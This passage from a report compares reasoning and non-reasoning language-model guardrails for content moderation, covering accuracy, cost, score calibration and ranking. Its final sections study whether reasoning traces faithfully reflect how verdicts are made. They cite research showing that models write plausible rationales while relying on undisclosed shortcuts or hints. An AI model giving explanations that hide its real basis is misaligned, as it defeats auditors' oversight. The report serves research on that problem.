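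Most of the gain came from cases where the default categories would have given the wrong answer. When the supplied rules permitted something normally considered unsafe, reasoning raised accuracy from 68.0% to 72.2%. When a new rule prohibited something normally considered safe, reasoning raised accuracy from 54.2% to 57.0%, which means the model still missed 43% of what the new rules prohibited.

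Both tests rely heavily on synthetic material. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used language models to write the policies and most of the labels, and they suggest testing next on policies from real deployments.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with text closer to online comments. Its benchmark draws on public moderation datasets, and a language model sometimes merged several short texts into one. In one task, the rules depended on the setting. For example, shopping reviews could not contain any insults, while live chat at an esports event could contain most of them. The other task was to list every kind of violation in a comment.

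Two general-purpose models performed both tasks with reasoning on and off. The scores for the second task are macro F1, which gives rare kinds of violation the same weight as common ones.

| Model | Reasoning | Changed rules (F1) | Listing all violations (macro F1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Off | 0.60 | 0.57 | 9.7 s |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | On | 0.65 | 0.47 | 70.0 s |
| GLM-4.5 | Off | 0.57 | 0.58 | 4.6 s |
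| GLM-4.5 | On | 0.55 | 0.52 | 11.2 s |

Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning can be counterproductive, perhaps because a long chain of thought leads the model away from the literal instructions. That fits the listing task, where both models did worse with reasoning, but it fits the changed rules less well, since DeepSeek improved by five points. DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of the three models that labelled the benchmark, so its score partly measures agreement with its own earlier answers, and the labelling may have favoured either the reasoning or the non-reasoning mode.

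However, the listing task suggests that reasoning does not always help with complicated policies. A model can reason to a good overall verdict and still leave out some of the rules that a post breaks. In the same benchmark, adding two worked examples to the prompt improved performance on changed rules by about three points on average across six models, and this takes less compute than turning reasoning on.

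### Learning a policy from a few hundred labels

Platforms often need to enforce a rule before they have many labels for it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collects these labels. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then take a couple of months to train, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need correcting. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

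The team compared two ways of training a language model on three moderation tasks from Meta's own products. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate correct answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to each case, then makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands.

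The choice of training examples also mattered. On one task, the team had a model answer each of 677 cases six times, then trained on only the 61 where its answers disagreed. This gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for training on the full set.

This finding is encouraging for platforms with new rules, but it comes from a comparison of two training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of writing a trace. The Meta team's experiment with rewards comes closer to isolating it. The team first rewarded the language model Qwen 3 8B only for a correct verdict in the right format, then added a reward for reasoning of a suitable length, and finally one for the quality of the reasoning. A second language model assessed quality by checking, for instance, whether the reasoning had compared two profile pictures correctly.

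| What training rewarded | F1 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| The above, plus length | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| The above, plus quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.71 |

Longer reasoning alone did not help this model, but better reasoning appeared to. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A second model improved from 0.47 to 0.60 with the same rewards, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the judging model also gave the classifier detailed feedback on how to apply the policy, which could account for some of the gain.

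In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) also found that guardrail models that reason needed only a fraction of the training data to compete with models that don't. Their controlled experiments emphasized custom policies. This doesn't necessarily contradict Na, who had plenty of labels and one fixed definition of harm, because reasoning seems to help more when labels are scarce.

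### What reasoning costs in time

Kazemi Rad and colleagues timed several guardrails on the same hardware. The F1 scores are averages over five public benchmarks and the team's own set of unfamiliar policies. DynaGuard is another guardrail that accepts custom policies.

| Classifier | Reasoning | Average F1 | Seconds per case | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 74.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
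| DynaGuard 8B | Off | 83.3 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard 8B | On | 83.9 | 6.7 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low effort | 90.5 | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Medium effort | 90.0 | 22.1 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | High effort | 82.0 | 63.0 | 1,600 |
| AdaGuard | Off | 89.3 | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard | On for every policy | 89.7 | 11.6 | 1,069 |
| AdaGuard | On for policies it rates as hard | 90.3 | 7.5 | 669 |

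At low effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the highest average of any model tested. At high effort, it took nearly eight times as long and its average fell by 8.5 points. Longer reasoning may have led the model to replace correct verdicts with wrong ones, but software that cut off long traces before the verdict would produce the same pattern. That possibility is one reason to follow OpenAI's advice not to cap the output. OpenAI recommends higher effort for policies whose parts interact, but a platform would need to test whether it helps on its own policy before adopting it.

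DynaGuard and AdaGuard show more directly how much time reasoning adds, because each row compares two settings of the same model. Turning reasoning on made DynaGuard nearly three times slower and raised its F1 by 0.6 points. Reasoning about every policy made AdaGuard more than four times slower and raised its F1 by 0.4 points. These gains are averages over mostly familiar kinds of harm, and the gains on hard policies are larger.

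AdaGuard's third mode is meant to keep those gains with less reasoning. The model rates each policy as easy or hard for the given text and writes reasoning only for the hard ones. To teach it when reasoning was worthwhile, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had it judge the same cases again without reasoning during training. The model received the largest reward when reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when reasoning had made a right verdict wrong. When trained without this comparison, it soon learned to reason about almost everything. Adding the comparison and a second model to grade the quality of the reasoning reduced this to roughly a third of the policies, with about the same accuracy.

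### Filtering first and reasoning later

The usual way to control the cost of running a reasoning model is to have a cheaper classifier select the content it assesses. OpenAI does this with Safety Reasoner, using smaller, faster classifiers. In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes later if it finds a problem. On a social platform, that would mean some posts were visible before they were assessed.

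In the earlier example, a label-only classifier scored 258 of a platform's 10,000 posts above 0.8. At low effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would need more than 22 hours to judge all 10,000 one at a time, but about 35 minutes for the 258. A platform would run many copies in parallel, but it would still pay for the computation.

The reasoning model can catch only the rule-breaking posts that the filter passes on. In that example, 40 of the 200 rule-breaking posts scored below 0.8, so the reasoning model would never receive them. The platform could lower the threshold, but the reasoning model would then have more posts to judge.

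This arrangement handles new exceptions better than new prohibitions. A filter trained on past decisions would probably flag the quoted slur, and the reasoning model could then apply the exception and clear it. If the forum banned something it had always allowed, the filter would not have learned to flag it, so those posts would not reach the reasoning model. The forum would have to update the filter or send the reasoning model a sample of unflagged posts.

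SingGuard puts the filter and the reasoning in one model, using a method called early exit. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe". Bai and colleagues define its confidence as the probability it gave that word divided by the combined probability of both words. If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, its confidence would be 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. The model stops there if its confidence reaches the operator's threshold. Otherwise it writes out a check of the content against each rule and gives a final answer, which can differ from the first.

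| SingGuard mode | Seconds per case | Accuracy when rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.43 | 71.95% |
| Early exit | 0.67 | 73.83% |
| Always reasons | 7.28 | 74.15% |

Early exit kept most of the gain from reasoning in about a tenth of the time that full reasoning takes. If each case that needed reasoning took the usual 7.28 seconds, the model must have used reasoning in fewer than one case in ten.

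The method depends on the model having low confidence in its first answer whenever that answer is likely to be wrong. It can fail when a new rule is introduced, because the model may assign high confidence to a judgment that was right under the old rules. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence figure may be unreliable on unfamiliar content. When the model stops early, it returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so moderators get most verdicts without reasons or a rule.

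### From chatbot prompts to social media posts

Most of these results come from tests on chatbot conversations. Na's benchmarks and most of those used to test AdaGuard consist of prompts and replies. The main exceptions are the comments that Dong and colleagues collected and the three tasks from Meta's products.

The meaning of a social media post may depend on who wrote it and what else they have posted. The prompt template that Liu, Lu and colleagues used at Meta therefore includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent content. A benchmark of isolated prompts can't show whether reasoning helps a classifier combine such details.

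Current benchmarks may also be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, as Na acknowledges. LeanGuard matched the smallest GuardReasoner model while reading at most the first 512 tokens of each conversation. This result is therefore strong evidence about routine guardrail work but weaker evidence about posts whose verdict depends on a policy exception.

Test scores may not carry over even from one kind of post to another. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 on shopping reviews to 0.51 on esports chat, where the rules permitted most insults. They suggest that models may react more to offensive words than to the rule they are given. A reasoning trace may help with that, but it can't supply context the model lacks, such as the background to the Brazilian football post.

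A platform could test whether reasoning makes verdicts more accurate on its own content by repeating Na's comparison with its own posts, and with its policy in the prompt. It would need to report results separately for posts that fall under exceptions, because there are so few of them that errors on them would barely change the overall average.

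## What reasoning does to the confidence score

Accuracy measures a classifier at a single threshold. For triage, a platform also needs a score that ranks rule-breaking posts above permitted ones, so that it can choose a threshold to suit its tolerance for errors. In the experiments below, reasoning often made verdicts slightly more accurate but made the scores much worse at separating violations from permitted text.

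### How to read a score from a language model

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the position where the verdict belongs, software can compute a token score by dividing the probability of "Unsafe" by the combined probability of "Unsafe" and "Safe", much as in SingGuard's early exit.

*Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), compared token scores with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the researchers gave the model a text followed by the start of an answer, `{"classification": "`, and read the probabilities of the two labels. With reasoning on, they let the model finish its reasoning before adding the classification field and reading the same probabilities.

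Anyone who runs a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can get its token scores. A platform that uses a model through a company's API may not be able to. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) could not get token scores from OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini because the API hides them.

### Why the score moves towards 0 or 1

A reasoning model has usually written its answer in the trace before it outputs a verdict. If the trace for the quoted slur ends "the exception applies, so this is permitted", the next token is almost certain to be 0, even if the case was doubtful.

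Liu and colleagues at Meta found that scores clustered at the two extremes when models judged content from Meta's own products against a written policy. They attribute this to the score being P(y | r, q), the probability of verdict y given both the prompt q and the reasoning trace r. A platform wants P(y | q), the probability given the prompt alone.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three sizes of the language model Qwen3. They generated 64 reasoning traces for each text in a sample from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Depending on the model's size, 94.6% to 99.8% of the traces ended in a verdict with a probability above 0.99, and wrong verdicts scored as high as right ones.

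Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning trace for a text with one it had written for a different text, which had led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model usually gave the new verdict a probability close to 1 as well. They conclude that the verdict token is an "extraction step". Its probability measures how clearly the trace points to a label, not how likely the label is to be correct.

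The same thing happens in search engines that use a language model to score how relevant a document is to a query. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025), a model that reasoned first gave almost no document a score between 0.1 and 0.9. When its reasoning was suppressed, 21.4% of its scores fell in that range.

### Apple's test at a strict false-positive rate

Chegini and colleagues tested eleven models on two tasks. Three were fine-tuned for one of the tasks. The other eight were untuned, and included five standard language models from the Llama and Qwen families and three models built to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1).

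The safety task was to decide whether a chatbot prompt or reply was safe, and it used nine datasets, including ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. The instructions for this task contained no written policy, only the question of whether the text was safe or unsafe. The other task, hallucination detection, was to check whether a supplied document supported an answer, and it used six datasets.

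For each model, the team raised the threshold until it flagged no more than 1% of permitted texts, then measured recall. The table gives average results, in percent, for six of the models on the safety task.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% with reasoning | Recall at 1% without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
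| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning lowered average recall at the strict threshold in every model tested on safety, though by only two points in some. It improved accuracy less consistently, since two of the models in the table became less accurate.

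The largest loss was in the Llama model that the team had fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's examples. At its default threshold of 0.5, with reasoning on, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of permitted ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% reduced its recall to 13.8%, and on two of the nine datasets it caught no harmful texts.

The model's mistakes scored as high as its correct verdicts. Suppose 3% of permitted posts score above 0.99. To flag only 1% of permitted posts, a platform has to set its threshold above 0.99, where a difference such as 0.9990 versus 0.9996 is little help in telling which post breaks a rule. Most violations score in the same narrow range, so the higher threshold also misses many of them.

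The team took a safe prompt from ToxicChat that the untuned Llama-3-8B had wrongly flagged, stopped the model after each token of its reasoning, and read the score it would have given at that point. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. Averaged over many wrongly flagged texts, the probability also rose steadily towards 100%. Some rise was inevitable because the team had selected texts that ended up above the threshold, but this doesn't explain why the scores came so close to 100%.

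Reasoning also corrects many false positives. In one analysis, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. False positives fell by more than half, but raising the score threshold could no longer easily remove the rest.

### When reasoning helped

The clearest exception was CovidQA, a hallucination dataset of questions about Covid-19. QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute the higher recall to the model's few false positives on this dataset. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at its default threshold, so the threshold had to rise very little to bring that rate down to 1%.

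K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 also did much better with reasoning on CovidQA. Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, did worse, scoring 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without it. Reasoning did not always help even when the model had a document to check against. QwQ-32B had lower recall with reasoning on four of the six hallucination datasets.

This matters for policy-conditioned classifiers, which also check one text against another. If reasoning nearly eliminates false positives on a particular policy, it may also improve recall at a strict threshold. The Apple study doesn't show how often that happens, because none of its safety tests supplied a policy.

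### The same loss in LeanGuard's tests

Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard, the small label-only encoder, and a reasoning guardrail. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning model's was 10.1%. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Apple's comparison is stronger evidence of reasoning's effect because it used the same untuned models with reasoning on and off.

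*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, also by Na, reports that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guardrail for text and images were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### What this would mean for a million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% break its rules. That gives 10,000 violations and 990,000 permitted posts. If the fine-tuned Llama model performed as it did in Apple's tests, the platform would get these results:

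| False-positive rate | Permitted posts flagged | Violations caught with reasoning | Violations caught without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 370 | 1,980 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 1,380 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 49,500 | 4,600 | 6,260 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the platform gets 9,900 false alarms either way, but it catches 4,000 violations without reasoning and 1,380 with it. Reasoning therefore lowers precision from 29% to 12%, so a much smaller share of the flagged posts that reviewers check are real violations.

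At the default threshold, the reasoning model would catch 7,690 violations but also flag about 151,000 permitted posts. Few platforms could use that threshold, although it is the one where reasoning made this model more accurate.

These figures come from chatbot text, and recall on social media posts could be quite different.

### When the model states its own confidence

A model can also write its confidence as part of its answer. OpenAI's sample output for gpt-oss-safeguard includes the confidence rating "high". Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared that number with the token score from the same prompt. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the safety data.

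| Score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Token scores without reasoning were clearly the best. Reasoning improved stated confidence, but after reasoning the two kinds of score were almost equally poor. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, however, stated confidence after reasoning had much higher recall than token scores after reasoning (29.0% against 6.7%).

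However, when the share of permitted posts flagged had to stay below 1%, stated confidence caught no violations on four of the nine datasets with reasoning and on five without it. Chegini and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model writes few distinct values. If it gives 95 to many posts, a threshold must flag all of them or none. When the group with the highest score contains more than 1% of permitted posts, the only way to stay below the limit is to flag nothing.

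A scale of "low", "medium" and "high" is coarser still. If gpt-oss-safeguard marked 3% of permitted posts as violations with "high" confidence, a platform could not use that scale to lower the false-positive rate to 1%. It would need the token score or another way to rank the posts within the "high" group.

### Why calibration doesn't fix the ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of verdicts with 80% confidence should be correct. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scored every violation 0.51 and every permitted post 0.50 would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

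The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a fixed number called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. With a temperature of 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71 and 0.999 becomes 0.80, so the scores are less extreme but stay in the same order. Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models, which reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

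Temperature scaling can't recover the violations lost in Apple's tests. It preserves the order of the scores, and as Na points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order.

In all six of Hu's models, a stated confidence from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the token score but worse at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. A platform that compared only calibration error would therefore choose stated confidence, even though the token score is more useful for triage.

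One of Hu's results runs against the general pattern. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had a calibration error of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, and was also better at ranking its errors. But the ordinary version wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the two versions were trained differently. The result does show that a reasoning model can have better confidence scores than a poor model that doesn't reason.

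A score that is well calibrated on a test set can also be miscalibrated on a platform. About half of Hu's test items were harmful, so a score calibrated on them would overstate the risk on a platform where only 1% of posts break the rules. The platform would have to recalibrate the score on its own posts.

### Averaging over several traces

Liu and colleagues tried to estimate the probability a platform wants, P(y | q), by averaging over the traces the model might write:

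P(y | q) = Σ P(y | r, q) × P(r | q)

The sum covers every possible trace r and weights each trace's score by how likely the model is to write that trace. There are too many traces to list, so the team sampled N of them and averaged their scores. If four traces produced violation scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02 for the same post, the average would be about 0.75, which reflects the disagreement among them.

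On one of Meta's tasks, averaging the score over several reasoning traces raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05, and the gain levelled off after about four traces. The baseline was a single trace generated without random variation. A single trace with random variation already gained 0.03 over that baseline, so averaging itself may have added only 0.02, while using several times the computation.

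The gain may be small partly because, as Na found, a new trace rarely changes the verdict. If every trace ends in the same verdict, the average stays close to 0 or 1.

Combining a model's stated confidence with how far its sampled answers agree may work better than using either signal alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that the combination, with two samples, separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone did, even when that signal used many more samples. But they tested it on mathematics, science and humanities questions rather than moderation, and the two signals complemented each other most in mathematics.

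### Asking for smaller answers first

Liu and colleagues had much more success on another Meta task by changing what the model writes after its reasoning trace. The model gives a first decision, answers several narrower questions, such as whether the content contains a URL, and then gives a final decision, which is used to compute the score.

Recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, rose less, from 0.77 to 0.89. This suggests that the ranking was already fairly good overall and that the worst problem was among the highest-scoring posts, where a platform needs precision.

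It is not obvious why this works, because the model has already committed to a first decision when it reaches the last one. Liu and colleagues say it encourages the model to reconsider. The narrower answers may sometimes conflict with the first decision, so that it no longer determines the final one. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for only one task, so a platform would need to test it on its own policy.

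### Changing the prompt or the training

An easier fix is to tell the model to be cautious. Chegini and colleagues added an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if the model was at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on and that percentage set to 90%, recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The models still did better overall without reasoning.

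Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained the model to move towards equal probabilities for each label at the verdict token when its verdict was wrong, and to stay confident when it was right. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, calibration error fell from 12.2 to 8.7 percentage points in the smallest model and from 11.0 to 7.1 in the middle one, with about the same accuracy. The method could also improve the ranking, because it treats right and wrong verdicts differently, but they did not measure recall at a strict false-positive rate.

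### Combining scores with and without reasoning

Another approach is to use a score produced before the reasoning trace. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a search model to write the same relevance label before and after its explanation. Ranking documents by the first label's score gave 72.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of search quality, compared with 68.2 for the second. Both rankings came from the same model and run, so this is good evidence that writing the explanation weakened the ranking, at least in search.

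Chegini and colleagues ran each model once with reasoning and once without, then combined the two scores with equal weight. They tested this mainly on hallucination detection, where the combined score raised QwQ-32B's recall on CovidQA to 79.2%, higher than in either mode alone.

The combination was also tested on the safety data with five untuned models. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from 3.1 points below to 1.3 points above the result without reasoning, so it did not reliably catch more violations. But its accuracy was never more than 0.1 points below that of reasoning alone. For a platform that already generates a reasoning trace, the extra pass adds little computation, because the model has to produce only the verdict.

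## Whether the explanation reflects how the decision was made

OpenAI's guide treats a classifier's reasoning trace as a record for auditors, which assumes that the trace reports what produced the verdict. Experiments on guardrails support only part of that assumption. The verdict usually follows from the trace's conclusion, but there is much less evidence that the reasons in the trace led to that conclusion.

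### Four properties of an explanation

In the earlier example, a forum user quotes a slur to report it, and the forum's policy has an exception for such posts. Suppose a classifier permits the post and returns this rationale: "The post quotes a slur in order to report it, so the exception applies." That rationale can be good or bad in four separate ways.

| Property | Question | How to check it |
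|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it convince a reader? | Ask readers |
| Grounding | Does it apply the policy correctly to the post? | Compare it with the policy and the post |
| Entailment | Does the verdict follow from it? | Compare it with the verdict |
| Faithfulness | Did these reasons produce the verdict? | Experiment on the model |

The terms grounding and entailment come from *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails that write out their reasoning. Anyone with the policy, the post and the output can check an explanation for both. Those materials aren't enough to check faithfulness, which concerns what happened inside the model.

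Suppose the classifier learned to permit posts containing the word "reported" because many permitted posts in its training data contained it. It permits the quoted slur for that reason, then writes the rationale above. The rationale is plausible and grounded, and it entails the verdict, but it isn't faithful, because the classifier would have permitted the post even if the policy had no exception.

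The fault would appear with a post such as "Reported this [slur] to the moderators. Go and tell him what you think." It uses the slur as an insult and urges others to contact the target, but the classifier would allow it because it contains the word "reported". An auditor who had read only the first rationale would have no reason to expect this mistake.

Explanations can also have other combinations of these properties. "The forum allows slurs between friends" might convince someone who hasn't read the policy, but the policy contains no such rule. If the model explained the exception correctly and then blocked the post, its explanation would be grounded but would not entail the verdict. "Permitted because it contains the word 'reported'" would be faithful but would convince nobody, and an auditor would find it the most useful of these explanations because it identifies the fault.

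### The argument for auditing by reading

The argument that reviewers can audit a classifier by reading its explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model writes down reasons for its verdict.
2. Those reasons produced the verdict.
3. A reviewer can therefore find out why the model made an error by reading them.

Any model with a reasoning trace satisfies the first premise, at least in the sense that it writes text in the form of reasons. The second premise is a claim about cause and effect, so reading the text can't settle it. Testing it requires changing the reasons, or whatever else might have caused the verdict, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

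If the second premise is false, a reviewer can still find mistakes in the explanation, such as an invented rule, but an explanation without mistakes is no longer evidence that the model decided the case properly.

The premise holds only if the reasons lead the model to the conclusion of its trace and that conclusion determines the verdict. Researchers have tested both steps, and the evidence is stronger for the second.

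### From the conclusion to the verdict

In an experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, swapping in a reasoning trace with the opposite conclusion nearly always flipped the verdict. This is strong evidence that the verdict depends on the trace.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways the step can still fail. In under-enforcement, the model's reasoning describes the content as harmful, but the model passes it. In over-enforcement, the reasoning describes the content as acceptable, but the model blocks it. On the forum, a model would under-enforce if it wrote that a post breaks H3 by urging followers to contact someone, and then returned 0.

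To measure such failures, Wang and colleagues had a language model act as a judge. It gave each output a score from 1 to 10 for grounding and another for entailment, and they combined the two into a consistency score:

S = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

The weight λ sets how much grounding counts. An entailment score of 10 means the reasoning fully supports the verdict, while 1 to 3 means a severe contradiction. An output that scores below a chosen threshold for entailment counts as a gap between reasoning and verdict.

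Wang and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and they developed a two-stage training method to reduce them. In the first stage, the language model DeepSeek-R1 writes a rationale given the policy, a text and the correct verdict. The team discards rationales with low consistency scores and trains the guardrail on the rest.

In the second stage, the team identifies which attention heads (the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text) matter most for writing the rationale and which matter most for the verdict. It then trains the model to keep the two groups' activity in the same relationship as in highly consistent examples. The two groups only partly overlap, which suggests how a model could write a good rationale but reach its verdict through a somewhat different process.

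The table gives results for the version with 7 billion parameters, tested on chatbot prompts and replies.

| Training | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, replies | F1, prompts | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02 | 8.42 | 69.94 | 68.05 |
| First stage only | 9.11 | 9.09 | 81.10 | 80.78 |
| Both stages | 9.39 | 9.41 | 81.58 | 81.65 |

Both kinds of failure became rarer after training on the filtered rationales, and rarer still after the second stage. The averages in the table don't show how many contradictions remain, because a model that scored 10 on 93% of cases and 1 on the other 7% would average 9.37, close to the best result.

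The judge is also instructed to deduct points for missed types of harm and ignored context, so a low entailment score can mean that the reasoning is weak but still matches the verdict. In a separate comparison on prompts, a standard training method based on pairs of better and worse outputs scored higher than the full ConsisGuard method on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). Wang and colleagues think such gains in consistency may be superficial, but their score is based only on the text, so it can't rule out the same problem in their own method.

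People checked whether the reasoning matched the verdict for another guardrail, ARBITER. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) explains that ARBITER writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, then the best case for calling it unsafe, and then a short deliberation that chooses between them. It then names the winning side and gives its final label.

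Two annotators read 200 of these traces. In about 15% of them, the deliberation did not match the final label. The deliberation was correct in about 80% of cases, whereas the final label was correct for about 86% of prompts in the full test set. The model therefore seems to have sometimes reached the right label despite a poor deliberation. Its deliberations were limited to about 40 tokens, so some may have ended before the model made a clear choice.

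An automatic check that compared only the named winner with the final label would have missed most of this, because the two matched in 99.5% of cases.

### From the reasons to the conclusion

A trace can determine the verdict even if the reasons in it didn't lead to its conclusion. The model might reach a conclusion when it reads the post, generate reasons to support it, and then copy the conclusion into the verdict. Replacing the whole trace would flip the verdict in that case too.

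Na argues from two tests that reasoning guardrails work roughly like this. In the first, Na had a guardrail write several new traces for each input and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs.

The second test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal state. Na fitted the probe to the state at the verdict, then applied it to states from the beginning and middle of the trace. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the model reaches its verdict before it writes the trace, and that the trace only justifies that verdict.

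The re-sampling result doesn't establish that the model reached its verdict before reasoning, because sound reasoning would also produce stable verdicts. If the quoted slur clearly falls under the exception, a model that reasons correctly from the policy should apply the exception in every trace.

Na defines the early opinion as the answer the model would give from the input alone. Re-sampling compares traces with one another, not with that answer, so it can't reveal a step that every trace needs and contains. Tests that turn reasoning off are more informative here. In the Apple study, Llama-3-8B cleared most of its false positives when it reasoned, so writing a trace changed the outcome for those texts. But Llama-3-8B was an untuned general-purpose model, and a guardrail trained to imitate written justifications may behave differently.

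The probe is better evidence of an early decision, but a flat average can hide individual cases that moved in opposite directions. A confidence of 0.67 is also low for the moment of the verdict, when reasoning guardrails typically give their chosen label a probability close to 1. The probe may detect an early, general impression of harm but miss what turns it into a decision. In Apple's ToxicChat example, the probability of "unsafe" climbed sharply during the trace.

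Islam and colleagues tried a different test. Besides its reasoning, ARBITER lists the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe. The team took unsafe prompts that the model had correctly flagged, deleted the listed phrases, ran the model again, and measured the average fall in the probability of "unsafe":

Comprehensiveness = (1/N) × Σ (p_before − p_after)

The test showed that ARBITER relies on the phrases it lists. This is useful evidence about which words matter, but little evidence that the written reasoning reflects how the model decided. Deleting a slur from an abusive post should make any competent classifier less likely to flag it, including one that writes no reasoning. The test also can't show why ARBITER permitted something, since the model lists phrases only for unsafe verdicts.

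A more direct test would change only one reason in the trace. For the quoted slur, a researcher could replace "the author reported the account" with "the author is mocking the account's owner", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model still concluded that the exception applies, the original reason probably had little effect on the decision. A related test deletes or reorders rules in the policy instead.

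### What research on other tasks has found

Such experiments began outside moderation. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the basis of its answer. Islam and colleagues cite this result as a reason to test guardrails. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it to see how the answers changed. Such work suggests that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result for a model on one task doesn't show that its reasoning will be faithful on another.

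Those models predate the current models trained to reason at length. Researchers have since tested these newer models by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes one such study, which found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason. But the study used only one kind of hint, a suggested answer, to test whether the model would defer to it.

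In a second study, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If moderation models behave similarly, auditors would tend to miss the shortcuts that usually give the right answer. For example, the hypothetical classifier that relies on the word "reported" would be right about most posts with that word, and its traces might never mention it.

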